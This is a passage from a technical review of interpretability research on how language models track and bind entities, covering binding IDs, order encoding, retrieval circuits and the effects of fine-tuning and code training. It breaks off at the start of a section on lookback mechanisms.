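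The tasks probably account for more of it. The tuned OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters scored 55.3% on the explicit test and 78.0% on the implicit one, with the same kinds of story. The boxes task has only an explicit test, which is more demanding because leaving out a single object makes the whole answer wrong. Smaller models also had trouble with the required format, but that cannot fully explain their poor results. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* restricted the output to the correct form, and Llama 2 7B still did no better than guessing on boxes that an operation had affected.

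How a text describes changes also matters. After five updates, Llama 3 70B was right about the lights 88% of the time and about the swaps 32% of the time. A room's light depends only on the last switch pressed that affects it, so a reader can ignore everything earlier. With several swaps, the reader has to trace the apple from one swap to the next, because the sentences name the people but not what they are holding. The stories resemble the lights because, in the printed examples, the last sentence to mention an object always gives its location.

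These comparisons make it doubtful that entity tracking requires a particular model size. A network the size of T5 can learn to answer the boxes questions, while a model with 70 billion parameters can lose track of an apple after three swaps. An obvious missing experiment is to give the Pythia models an implicit version of the boxes task, with the same boxes and operations but a choice between two continuations. This would separate the effect of the task's content from that of its answer format, though it would not settle whether training on code is necessary, since the training data for both Pythia and OLMo 2 included some code.

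### Two ways to reach the same answer

Even a perfect score on the hardest of these tasks would not show how the model got its answers. Suppose that Ann holds an apple, Ben a banana and Cal nothing. Ben swaps with Cal, and then Ann swaps with Ben. A model could find what Ben is holding by updating what each person holds after every swap. It could also wait for the question and work backwards. Ben last swapped with Ann, who had not swapped before, so he has her apple. Working backwards does not require the model to establish what Cal is holding.

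Even if a test asks about every person or every box, the model could do a new search of the text for each part of its answer. A decline in accuracy with the number of updates also does not show whether the model is searching the text or updating a state, because longer texts give it more sentences to search and combine and more opportunities to make a mistake in an update.

When models write out their reasoning, they sometimes use a method that does not track the whole situation. When Rezaee and colleagues replaced the swaps with movements of a stated number of steps, many models became more accurate. Their replies tended to add up all of one person's movements, ignoring the order in which people moved. But a model may use a different method when it answers immediately.

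Behavioural tests can provide evidence against a particular method if that method predicts unusual mistakes, as Tang and colleagues later showed with removed objects. But they first had to look inside the model to identify the method. Their probes of the 2023 model CodeLlama-13B recovered the contents of the queried box at the last word of the question far better than the locations of objects across all the boxes. This suggests that the model starts searching for the contents when the question arrives.

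## Patching experiments that reveal binding IDs

A model that starts searching only when the question arrives needs something to search by. To answer where Bob lives, it has to pick one country out of several it has already read, and nothing in the word "Thailand" points to Bob. Feng and Steinhardt used activation patching to find out what the activations at such words contain. They worked mainly with LLaMA-30B, a model from 2023, and with texts such as this one:

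> Alice lives in the capital of France. Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. Which city does Bob live in?

The correct answer is Bangkok, which the model knows from pretraining to be the capital of Thailand.

### How a marker can pair people with countries

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that LLaMA attaches an abstract marker, called a binding ID, to both members of each pair. Alice and France get ID 0, and Bob and Thailand get ID 1. In their account, when the question names Bob, the model finds the ID attached to his earlier mention, looks for the country with the same ID, and gives its capital. They proposed this over two alternatives, in which the model either copies Alice's name into the activations at "France" or records nothing and, once the question comes, looks for the country nearest to the name.

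They also proposed a simple form for the attachment, in which the model adds one vector to another:

activation at entity e = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

activation at attribute a = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_E(e) represents the person's identity, f_A(a) represents the country's identity, and the binding vectors b_E(k) and b_A(k) represent ID *k* for the person and the country, respectively. These two vectors need not be equal, as long as later layers treat them as a match.

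On this account, the model links Alice to France only through matching markers at their separate tokens, so the activation at "France" contains nothing specific to Alice. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, the residual stream at a single token holds the contents of every square.

### Replacing one activation replaces one fact

Suppose a second text says that Carol lives in the capital of Japan and Dan in the capital of Peru. The researchers would save the activations at "Japan" in every layer and write them over those at "France" in the first text. They kept the activations at all other words of the description fixed so that the change could not spread through them.

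When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at "France" with those at "Japan" from the text about Carol, the model placed Alice in Tokyo and still placed Bob in Bangkok, as expected if the "Japan" activations contain only the country and ID 0. If they had contained Carol's name, they would have matched nobody in the text about Alice and Bob. With Carol's activations in place of Alice's, the model likewise answered questions about Carol with Alice's city. When the researchers replaced both Alice and France, the model placed Carol in Tokyo and, when asked about Alice, spread its probability almost evenly over the possible answers.

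They call this property factorizability because the stored description splits into parts that an experimenter can swap one at a time. A part can span more than one token. For example, information about a person also appeared at the token after the name, so the researchers replaced the activations at both.

### Moving activations barely matters

The model might still match transplanted activations to their partners by position, since "Japan" takes the place of "France", in the same sentence as "Alice". To test this, Feng and Steinhardt used the fact that LLaMA applies position within each attention head, when the head compares two tokens, instead of adding it to the residual stream at the start. An experimenter can therefore change the position the heads use for a vector without changing the vector itself.

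The researchers gradually shifted the positions of the two people's activations until they had swapped places. If the model paired each person with the nearest country, it would now answer that Alice lives in Bangkok, but its answers hardly changed. Shifting the countries had a small, gradual effect. A country became a more probable answer as it moved later in the text, whichever person the question was about.

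Feng and Steinhardt treat this effect as a general preference for later words and correct for it. They subtract from each answer's log probability its median over all the texts and questions, then check which answer scores highest. The correction is fair for their purpose, because a preference that is the same for Alice and Bob can't contain information about who lives where. But the accuracies below therefore measure what the activations contain, and the model's uncorrected answers might be somewhat worse.

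Together, the two tests leave few alternatives to a binding ID. An activation moved into a text about other people is still matched with a partner there, so the match doesn't depend on the original partner's name. An activation that swaps positions with its counterpart is still paired with its original partner, so the pairing doesn't depend on position either. The link between "France" and "Alice" must therefore be in the two vectors themselves, and it must be something that the first pairs in all texts share.

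### Exchanging the markers

If the additive formulas are right, an experimenter can change who lives where without touching the identity of any person or country. Feng and Steinhardt took the activations at the second country in 500 sampled texts and at the first country in others, and averaged the difference. The countries vary from text to text, so their identities average out. What remains is the difference between the binding vectors:

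Δ_A = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

Adding Δ_A to the activation at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" exchanges their IDs:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | f_E(Alice) + b_E(0) | f_E(Alice) + b_E(0) |
| France | f_A(France) + b_A(0) | f_A(France) + b_A(1) |
| Bob | f_E(Bob) + b_E(1) | f_E(Bob) + b_E(1) |
| Thailand | f_A(Thailand) + b_A(1) | f_A(Thailand) + b_A(0) |

A question about Alice now leads from ID 0 to Thailand, and the answer should be Bangkok. Exchanging the IDs of the two people, with a vector Δ_E found in the same way, should reverse the answers too. Exchanging both the people's IDs and the countries' IDs should restore the original answers, because each person again has the same ID as the right country. These are the shares of answers that agreed with the original text:

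| Question about | No change | Countries' IDs exchanged | People's IDs exchanged | Both exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With two possible answers, a model guessing at random would score about 0.50, so scores near zero mean that the model reliably gave the other person's city. The added vectors do not simply damage the activations, since making twice as many edits restores the correct answers (last column). Random vectors of the same length left accuracy between 0.97 and 1.00.

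Exchanging binding IDs also affects reasoning that builds on the bindings. In a harder task, LLaMA-65B was also told that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on, and was then asked for Elizabeth's favourite colour. It had to go from Elizabeth to France, then to Paris, then to tan. It was right 73% of the time about the first person and 79% about the second. Exchanging the countries' IDs reduced these figures to 25% and 28%, and exchanging the people's IDs as well restored them to 71% and 77%.

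This is the same kind of evidence as the edits to Othello-GPT's board, where adding a direction for "mine" changed the predicted moves. That direction represents the contents of one particular square, whereas a binding vector has an effect only through the other vectors that match it and doesn't itself represent Alice or France.

### Distances between binding vectors

Binding IDs might be a fixed stock of separate labels, like the letters on the boxes. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-13B. They first gave both pairs in a text the same ID, which reduced accuracy to chance, because two people and two countries then all matched one another. They then added a new vector to each pair, made by mixing two measured differences in varying amounts:

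ηΔ(1) + νΔ(2)

where Δ(1) and Δ(2) are the differences between the first pair's binding vectors and those of the second and third pairs, and η and ν can be any numbers, including negative ones. When the two pairs received similar mixtures, the model remained confused. When the mixtures were far enough apart, it answered correctly again, even if neither matched an ID that the model had produced itself. Valid binding vectors therefore fill a continuous region, and the model can tell two of them apart only if there is enough distance between them. (Feng and Steinhardt later built probes on this region with a colleague.)

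Feng and Steinhardt guessed that some attention heads compare binding vectors directly. In each head, every token supplies a query vector and a key vector, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how strongly the first attends to the second. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) supports the guess, since it reports that queries and keys encode both the order in which a text presents groups of entities and the identity of the entity in the question.

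### One set of markers for many tasks

To test whether the model uses the same marking scheme across different kinds of text, Feng and Steinhardt erased the binding IDs in texts about three people and their capitals, then added binding vectors measured on other kinds of text. These vectors would be useless if each kind of text had its own scheme. With three possible answers, chance accuracy is 0.33.

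| Source of the binding vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same capitals task | 0.88 |
| All the people listed before all the countries | 0.87 |
| People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
| Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| Short biographies | 0.47 |
| No vectors added | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

The task that lists the people first uses sentences like "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively". Its vectors work almost as well as the original ones, so a binding ID can't just mark words that share a sentence or are next to each other. The result for biographies is weak, probably because each biography is about a sentence long and a binding vector measured at one token misses much of what the model stores.

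Feng and Steinhardt tested the method on LLaMA and Pythia models of various sizes, using texts with three entity-attribute pairs. They gave only the entities or only the attributes the ID of the next pair, with the last pair taking the first pair's ID, and measured how often the models' answers shifted to match. The answers shifted more reliably in larger models, and every sufficiently large model in both families showed the effect.

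Small networks can also learn binding IDs. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained a network with the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, around 90 million parameters, only on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". Swapping the IDs then made the network answer with the other attribute 100% of the time. The rate fell to 23% when the training texts used only five different words, and to 44% when every word always played the same role in training. When the training data has little variety, a network can apparently rely on cruder associations between particular words.

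Li and Webb also got a rate of 100% from a network without attention, and concluded that varied data matter more than the transformer design. But their sequences all have the same five-word layout. The second pair always occupies the third and fourth places, so a marker for "second pair" and a marker for "third and fourth place" would give identical results. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that networks learn reusable markers, but it reveals little about what the markers encode.

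### Direct binding in a multiple-choice task

Feng and Steinhardt also found a task in which a model stores the pairing itself. The prompt lists two lettered options, followed by a film review to classify as positive or negative. In one version, "Negative" has the letter C and "Positive" has A. In another, the letters are swapped. "Negative" comes first in both, so under the binding-ID account, the activations for "Negative" should encode the word plus ID 0 in both versions, and copying them from one version to the other should change nothing.

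Copying only the activations at the last part of each option word and at the space after it was enough to make the model almost always use the letters from the other version. The activations at each option word must therefore have contained its letter. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding.

It is unclear why the model used a different method here. Word order cannot be the reason, because Alice also comes before France, so the activations at "France" could have encoded her name just as those at "Negative" encoded the letter. This experiment also used a different model, Tulu-13B, which had received further training on instructions, because LLaMA-30B couldn't do the task. The cause could be the multiple-choice format, the further training, or both. Whatever the cause, finding no binding IDs in a model doesn't show that the model has failed to bind anything.

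### Sorting boxes by order of introduction

Feng and Steinhardt measured each binding vector by averaging over pairs that came in the same position (first, second or third) in their texts. Their tests therefore could not distinguish IDs that are arbitrary labels from IDs that record order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, argued that the IDs record order. They define the order ID of an entity or attribute as its place in the order of introduction, whether or not the text relates it to anything else.

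Their texts put seven objects in seven boxes, for example the coffee in Box Z, the stone in Box M and the map in Box H, and end with "Box Z contains the". They ran Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, on 1,000 such texts and collected its activations at the box letter in the final sentence. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They gave the method no information about order, but the main direction it found in the eighth layer arranged the boxes by when the text had introduced them, whatever their letters.

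To test whether the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues changed the activation *x* at the letter of the first box to

*x*′ = *x* + *α*Bᵀ(B*x* + *βv*)

where B extracts the part of *x* that lies in the subspace found by the analysis, Bᵀ turns the result back into a full-sized vector, *v* is the length of one step, *β* is the number of steps and *α* sets the strength of the change. If the direction encodes order, one step should lead the model to the second object, two steps to the third, and so on. This is what happened in one text, where the unchanged answer was coffee:

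| Steps | Object expected | Object named |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stone | stone |
| 2 | map | map |
| 3 | coat | map |
| 4 | string | string |
| 5 | watch | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat |

The model named the map twice and skipped the coat. Dai and colleagues attribute such slips to the code being continuous. Each place in the order occupies a range along the direction, so a step of fixed length may stay within one range or jump over the next. Across many texts, an object was most favoured when the number of steps roughly equalled its place in the order. Similar edits also worked on Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

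For the unrelated pairs, the researchers replaced the statements about contents with phrases such as "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". Surprisingly, the objects and boxes still lined up by order almost as well as before. The direction therefore encodes the order of things in a text even when there is nothing to bind. The model can use this order for binding, but the order alone doesn't indicate that the apple is in the box.

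### How a marker can encode order and survive a move

A binding ID can encode order of introduction and still survive a change of position, partly because order and position are different quantities. Dai and colleagues put filler such as "I will find out that" in front of their texts, which moves every box to a later token but leaves the first box first. The direction they had found correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. They also inserted a run of "ah, ah" after the first pair, so that an interjection occupied the second box's original token position. Moving one step along the direction still made the model answer with the second object.

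The timing of each intervention explains the rest. Feng and Steinhardt moved activations that the model had already computed. These vectors already contained their markers, and the heads later matched them by comparing markers, regardless of position. The order of introduction therefore affects which marker the model assigns, but position has little effect on how the model later reads it.

The model might count people, objects or sentences, and these counts can differ. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, separated two of them with texts that begin "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. Using other texts, Zhou measured how the activation at the last token of the prompt, after the question, changes when the question switches from one fact to another. He then added the average change to the activation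 at the same position in a prompt with new names and foods.

In ordinary lists of four facts, the addition led Qwen2.5-7B to the intended fact 84.1% of the time, Gemma 3 4B 53.9% and Llama 3.1 8B 36.2%. Random vectors almost never did. In the texts with two people in one fact, vectors chosen by counting facts worked in 65.3% of cases for Qwen, 34.0% for Gemma and 12.1% for Llama. Vectors chosen by counting names never produced the predicted answer in any of the three models. The low figures for Llama mean that other methods may also be involved, but this evidence suggests that the model numbers facts rather than the people in them.

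Models learn this counting during pretraining. In OLMo 2 7B after 5 billion tokens, the activation following a question varied with the person named. By 42 billion tokens, it varied with the order of the facts, although the model still got about half of its answers wrong.

When a text states several facts about each person, a single number is not enough. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used descriptions that give, for example, each person's birthplace and current home. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the activation at each city encoded two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation. Plotted together, these activations formed a grid with a cell for each combination of person and relation. When the researchers moved a city's activation out of its cell, the model became less likely to give that city as the answer.

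The relation numbers in the grid seem to follow the order in which relations are first introduced rather than the order of words. In some texts, the first person's birthplace came before their home, but the order was reversed for later people. The cities largely kept the relation numbers set by the first person.

The grid experiments also fill a gap in the earlier work. In 2024, the group edited only the box letter in the question, whereas Feng and Steinhardt had edited the description. Nobody had directly shown that the order direction and the binding vectors were the same thing. In the grid experiments, editing the description along order directions changed what the model retrieved, as the binding-ID account predicts. Binding vectors may still contain more than order.

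Numbering facts by order makes later ones harder to tell apart. Zhou found that later facts in a list lie closer together in the activations than early ones, and that the model is harder to steer to facts that lie close to others. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that the model confuses binding vectors that are too similar. Consistent with this, *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that models do not rely on order alone when lists grow long.

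It also makes the code quite unlike a board representation. Othello-GPT's activations use the same direction for the square B4 in every game, but a language model marks the apple differently depending on whether it is the first object in the text or the fifth.

### Texts in which nothing moves

Every text in these experiments states its facts once and never revises them, and the bindings changed only because the experimenters changed them. Swapping two markers shows that the answer depends on them, but it is not evidence that a model ever changes a marker on its own when a text reports a change.

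It is also unclear how the scheme would handle an update. Suppose the text about Alice and Bob continues, "Alice then moved to Thailand." The IDs at the first "Alice" and at "France" would still match, because later text can't alter them. The new mention of Thailand might also receive Alice's ID, but the model would then need a way to select the newer match. If the new mention instead received the ID of the earlier "Thailand", it would match Bob. If the numbering is by facts, the move might become a third fact with its own number, and the model would need a way to let it override the first. Dai and colleagues list a related problem among the limits of their work: how a model assigns a number to something whose role changes during a text.

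## What further training changes

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model further, for example on conversations, code or mathematics. A model that then gets better at questions about boxes may have learned a new way to find an object or improved at the old one. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tried to determine which. They traced the attention heads that Llama 7B, a 2023 model, uses to retrieve the contents of a box, then looked for the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of it.

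Their task is simpler than the original boxes task. Each text puts one object in each of seven boxes, and nothing moves afterwards. With four of the boxes left out, a text looks like this:

> The key is in Box L, the computer is in Box Q, the document is in Box H. Box Q contains the

The description names the object before the box, but the question names the box first, so the model can't answer by finding an earlier copy of "Box Q contains the" and repeating the word that followed it. Picking one of the seven objects at random would give an accuracy of 0.14.

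### From the box letter to the object

Prakash and colleagues used path patching on 300 texts to find the heads involved. They paired each text with another that had different objects, box letters and question, and copied activations from the second into the first along one path at a time. They kept the paths where this most reduced the probability of the right answer. They started with the heads that directly affect the output, then looked for the heads that affect those, and so on back to the description.

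When the model answers, the information travels the other way, from the description to the output:

1. At the first "Q", five heads attend to the words of their own clause, "the computer is in Box Q", and write what they collect into the residual stream there. Prakash and colleagues named them structure readers.
2. At the second "Q", in the question, 20 position detectors attend back to the first "Q" and copy this information forward.
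3. At the final "the", seven position transmitters attend to the second "Q" and bring over the position of the right object.
4. Also at the final "the", but mostly in later layers, 40 value fetchers use that position to attend to "computer" and copy the object's identity, which the model then gives as its answer.

The box letters carry only the information about where to look, not the identity of the object, which stays at the word "computer" until the last step. Attention-blocking experiments supported this. Blocking the final "the" from attending to the "Q" of the question in the early layers, or to "computer" in later ones, hurt performance, while blocking its attention to a randomly chosen word did not.

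A further patching experiment provides evidence that the middle groups carry a position. Suppose a second text puts a magnet, a pot and a cross in Boxes R, Y and Z, and asks about Box Z. If a head carries the position of the right object, copying its activations into a run on the first text should make the model name the third object there, the document. Neither the cross nor Box Z appears in the first text, so the head could not have produced this answer by carrying an object or a letter. Prakash and colleagues ran an automatic search for heads with this effect, which selected 14 of the 20 detectors and five of the seven transmitters. All 40 value fetchers carried the object's identity. The tests detected no position, identity or letter in the structure readers, which are named only for the words they attend to.

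This position is more like a place in a list than a distance in words. With filler at the start of the second text, the transmitters still led the model to the object in the matching place 35% of the time. An extra clause about another object and box reduced this to 25%, as expected if the model counts such clauses. With a statement in the second text that the object was *not* in the box, the rate was 18%. These rates are all low, and Prakash and colleagues say more work is needed to characterise the code, but the results fit later evidence that models number the facts in a text.

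### The same heads in four models

The circuit has 72 heads, out of 1,024 in the model, although a few heads work at more than one token and count more than once. To test whether these were enough, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every other attention head with its average over many texts, which removes whatever is specific to the text at hand. They then compared the accuracy that remained with that of the intact model:

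faithfulness = accuracy of the circuit alone / accuracy of the whole model

They ran the same 72 heads, without adjustment, in the three fine-tuned models. Vicuna 7B had been fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared, and Goat 7B and FLoat 7B on the same set of synthetic arithmetic problems. Goat's training used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns small additions to them, while FLoat's could change every weight.

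| Model | Further training | Whole model | Base circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna 7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat 7B | arithmetic (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat 7B | arithmetic (all weights) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

As a control, the researchers drew ten random circuits with the same number of heads at each token. These circuits had an average accuracy of 0.00 or 0.01 in every model, so not just any 72 heads would suffice. But this control is easy to beat. Its scores are far below chance, so the damaged models were probably not naming any of the seven objects.

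Other heads in Llama can partly take over from the ones in this circuit, even though the circuit's faithfulness is 1.00. Removing the seven transmitters reduced the circuit's accuracy to 0.02 but the whole model's only to 0.23. Without the structure readers, the whole model still scored 0.58.

### A larger circuit after arithmetic training

Goat's accuracy is 16 points higher than Llama's. The 72 heads alone score 7 points higher in Goat than in Llama, so their improvement can explain a little under half of the gain. The rest depends on other heads. Prakash and colleagues repeated their search in Goat and FLoat and found a circuit of 175 heads in each, with the same four groups at the same tokens.

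That seems to sit badly with the claim that fine-tuning merely enhances what was there. The table shows how many heads survived in each group, out of the candidates with which the researchers started:

| Group | Llama | Goat | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 of 5 | 39 of 40 | 5 |
| Position detectors | 20 of 25 | 40 of 50 | 16 |
| Position transmitters | 7 of 10 | 28 of 30 | 6 |
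| Value fetchers | 40 of 50 | 68 of 80 | 27 |
| Total | 72 of 90 | 175 of 200 | 54 |

A quarter of the heads in Llama's circuit are missing from Goat's, although Prakash and colleagues describe Goat's larger circuit as roughly a superset of Llama's. The growth is also hard to measure. Path patching ranks heads without setting a cut-off, so the researchers had to choose how many candidates to consider, 90 for Llama and 200 for Goat. They then discarded heads that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance. Most of the apparent rise in structure readers, from 5 to 39, comes from starting with 5 candidates in Llama and 40 in Goat, because nearly all of them were kept.

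A less prominent result in the same paper supports its title better than the overlap does. When the researchers ran only the 175 heads of Goat's circuit in the untuned Llama, accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77. Silencing the other heads therefore closed 11 of the 16 percentage points between the models without changing any weights. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the silenced heads interfere with the right answer. If so, much of the ability that appears after arithmetic training may already have been present in Llama but masked by those heads. FLoat's circuit raised Llama's accuracy only to 0.69, so the size of this hidden ability is uncertain.

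The added heads also do the same jobs as the old ones. In both arithmetic-tuned models, the patching tests again showed that the detectors and transmitters carry position and the value fetchers carry the object. "Enhances existing mechanisms" fairly describes the change to this sequence of steps, but it would be misleading if taken to mean that the same 72 heads perform all the steps before and after tuning.

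### Copying activations from one model to another

To find where the gain came from, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. It runs two models on the same text, instead of one model on two texts, and copies a head's output from one model to the same head in the other. They copied from Goat or FLoat into Llama, one group of heads at a time.

Copying the outputs of the fine-tuned model's value fetchers into Llama raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Copying the outputs of the position transmitters also raised it substantially. Heads in the two models evidently still passed information to one another in the same form. If fine-tuning had changed that form, the copied outputs would have been little but noise to Llama.

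The result for the value fetchers is less informative than it looks, because these heads write the object's identity shortly before the model answers. Copying their outputs from a model that has found the right object comes close to copying the answer. Their outputs also reflect what Goat computed in earlier layers. This kind of patching identifies where information takes effect, which *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes from its source in the weights. The improvement reaches the answer through the value fetchers, but training may have produced it in earlier layers.

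The transmitters provide better evidence because they carry a position, which Llama's own value fetchers still had to use to find the object. The fetchers did this more accurately than with Llama's own signal, so arithmetic training had improved the position information in a form the untuned fetchers could use.

### Circuit studies since 2024

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, came closest to repeating the experiment. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, on the arithmetic data used for Goat and searched for its circuit by path patching. The whole model scored 0.85 on the boxes without changes, and the circuit alone scored 0.81, so a small set of heads also accounts for most of the performance in a newer model. They do not report a score for the model before arithmetic training, so their results do not confirm that the training helped.

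They then tried to transfer the mechanism to a model with 3 billion parameters by training only the heads they had matched to the larger model's circuit, about 11% of the total. Training these heads on the larger model's answers raised accuracy from 0.72 to 0.77. Accuracy reached 0.82 when the training also pushed each head's activations towards its counterpart's, but fell to 0.63 when the researchers paired the heads at random. Adjusting a small part of a network can therefore improve retrieval, provided the changes suit what each head already does. Unlike Goat, this model was trained on the boxes task itself.

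The main objection to the 2024 conclusion is that it rests on a task where Llama could already name the right object two times in three, so there was an existing mechanism to enhance. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, fine-tuned models on mathematical problems that the models had initially done badly on. In Pythia 1.4B, the connections in the circuit changed at two to three times the rate of the components. A count of shared heads, such as 54 out of 72, would not show these changes in connections.

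The criticism weakens the overlap figures, but not the tests of what each group carries or the successful transfer of activations between models. The two studies also differ because Wang and colleagues trained on the kinds of problem they tested, while Goat learned arithmetic and improved at the box task as a side effect. Fine-tuning may well reorganise a network more when the network starts without an adequate method.

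How much a circuit changes also depends on the training method. Vicuna, Goat and FLoat all learned by imitating example answers. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares this method with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers. At peak performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had preserved 15.8 percentage points more of the base model's circuit than imitation had. Results from the fine-tuned Llamas may therefore overstate how much a circuit changes under other kinds of training.

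Studies of other tasks have also found that further training builds on abilities the pretrained model already had. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) argues that further training tunes a pretrained mechanism for routing cues, and cites work in which models became better at using information in a prompt largely by reusing existing mechanisms. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether statements, some of them negated, were true. Probes could recover the answer almost perfectly from every model, but several pretrained models answered poorly until further training fixed this.

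Laubrock traced this repair in four models by copying activations between each model's versions from before and after further training. By the middle layers, the repair was in the activations at the words after the statement, much as the better position signal in Goat takes effect at the end of the question. In earlier layers, the activations at the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models. Further training can therefore change both how a model encodes a text and how it uses the encoding.

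### Arithmetic training when boxes change

Because nothing moves in the texts that Prakash and colleagues used, the circuit evidence is about better retrieval of fixed bindings, and does not show that fine-tuning makes a model better at updating them. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* contains a direct check, because its researchers gave Llama 7B and FLoat the original boxes task, with its operations. The percentages below separate the boxes that no operation had affected from the rest, and the guessing row pools the published baseline in the same way:

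| | Unaffected boxes | Affected boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 97.93 | 4.34 |
| FLoat 7B | 89.33 | 5.85 |
| Guessing | 41.06 | 14.06 |

Arithmetic training barely helped with boxes whose contents had changed, and both models did worse than guessing on them. It also made FLoat nearly nine points less accurate on boxes whose contents had not changed, although Prakash and colleagues had found a 16-point gain on that kind of question.

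The wording of the tasks probably explains much of this. In the original task, the description says "Box 0 contains the car", and the model answers in the same form after two worked examples. Llama can score almost perfectly by copying the whole phrase, which leaves little room for better retrieval to help. Prakash and colleagues reversed the order of object and box to prevent such copying, and the improvement appears in their version. The two results are compatible, but FLoat's loss suggests that its better retrieval does not extend to every way of asking about a fixed binding.

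Other mathematical training had no consistent effect. Mistral 7B's accuracy on boxes that had changed fell from 28.0% to 19.7% after training on worked solutions to mathematical problems, while Code Llama 34B's rose only from 45.5% to 47.9% after training on a broader mathematical collection. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of mathematics very well, because the set of worked solutions was tiny compared with the amounts of code in the same study, and the models given broader collections had already been trained on code.

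### Code and chat training

The effect of code was much clearer. The study compared base models from 2023 and early 2024 with versions that had received further training on code. Pooling its results over the different numbers of operations gives these percentages before and after the code training:

| Base model and code version | Unaffected boxes | Affected boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Code Llama 7B | 65.5 → 90.9 | 5.8 → 11.2 |
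| Llama 2 13B, Code Llama 13B | 77.1 → 95.7 | 17.9 → 40.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, Code Llama 70B | 99.0 → 99.4 | 49.2 → 59.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B, DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 71.8 → 97.2 | 6.5 → 38.4 |
| Gemma 7B, CodeGemma 7B | 95.8 → 91.3 | 24.0 → 30.2 |

Every code model did better on the boxes that had changed. DeepSeek and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gained the most, but they also improved by 19 to 25 points on boxes that required only copying, so some of their progress must come from doing the task more reliably in general. Llama 2 70B already answered the copying questions almost perfectly, so its ten-point gain is better evidence of improved tracking. Gemma's gain is also better evidence, because its copying got slightly worse.

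The amount of code may matter as much as model size. DeepSeek-Coder was trained on 2 trillion tokens of code and gained 32 points, while the Code Llama model of the same size was trained on 500 billion and gained five. The researchers suggest that code provides a strong training signal for tracking because a program is correct only if it keeps account of its variables' values. This explanation is plausible but untested, and some of the benefit could come from longer training, because none of the comparisons includes a model trained on the same amount of additional ordinary text. Writing a problem as code is also not enough by itself. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* that transformers still failed to track repeated reorderings presented as program traces.

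Training for conversation and instructions had a more mixed effect. It raised Llama 2 7B's score on affected boxes from 5.8% to 24.9%, but Llama 2 70B's only from 49.2% to 53.0%. The smaller model also improved by 22 points on unaffected boxes, so a better understanding of the prompt may explain much of its gain. This would match the OLMo 2 results, in which instruction tuning helped models answer questions about stories but did not improve their implicit tracking.

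The same kind of training had mixed effects on models that had already learned from code. It lowered DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy on affected boxes from 38.4% to 33.7%. Code Llama 13B gained ten points on boxes affected by one operation but became less accurate on those affected by three to six. Still, the best result in the study came from a model with both kinds of training, Code Llama 70B Instruct, which answered 64.9% of the questions about affected boxes correctly.

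These scores do not show which part of the network improved with training on code. Tang and colleagues later found heads with the same four roles in CodeLlama-13B, including when a text adds a new object, but they did not compare it with Llama 2 13B, the model it was built from. Copying activations between the two models on texts where objects move could show whether code training strengthened the route from box letter to object or gave the model a separate way of handling changes.

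## How a bound entity is retrieved from a long context

The heads that find an object in Llama 7B first bring the object's position to the end of the text, then use it to fetch the object's identity. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found a similar sequence in the newer, larger Llama 3 70B Instruct and described a more general form of it, which they call a lookback.

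### Pointers and addresses

A lookback begins when attention heads copy a piece of reference information, such as an order ID, to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token, called the address, sits beside content that the model may need, called the payload. The copy at the later token is called the pointer. An attention head turns the pointer into a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of earlier tokens. The address produces a matching key, so the head attends to that token and copies its payload forward. This suits a network that processes a description before the question, because it can label what it stores without working out every possible answer in advance.

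In a typical story from the study, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person cannot know. Llama 3 70B Instruct was right about 95% of the time. When the question is about Carla and the cup, the account has two steps:

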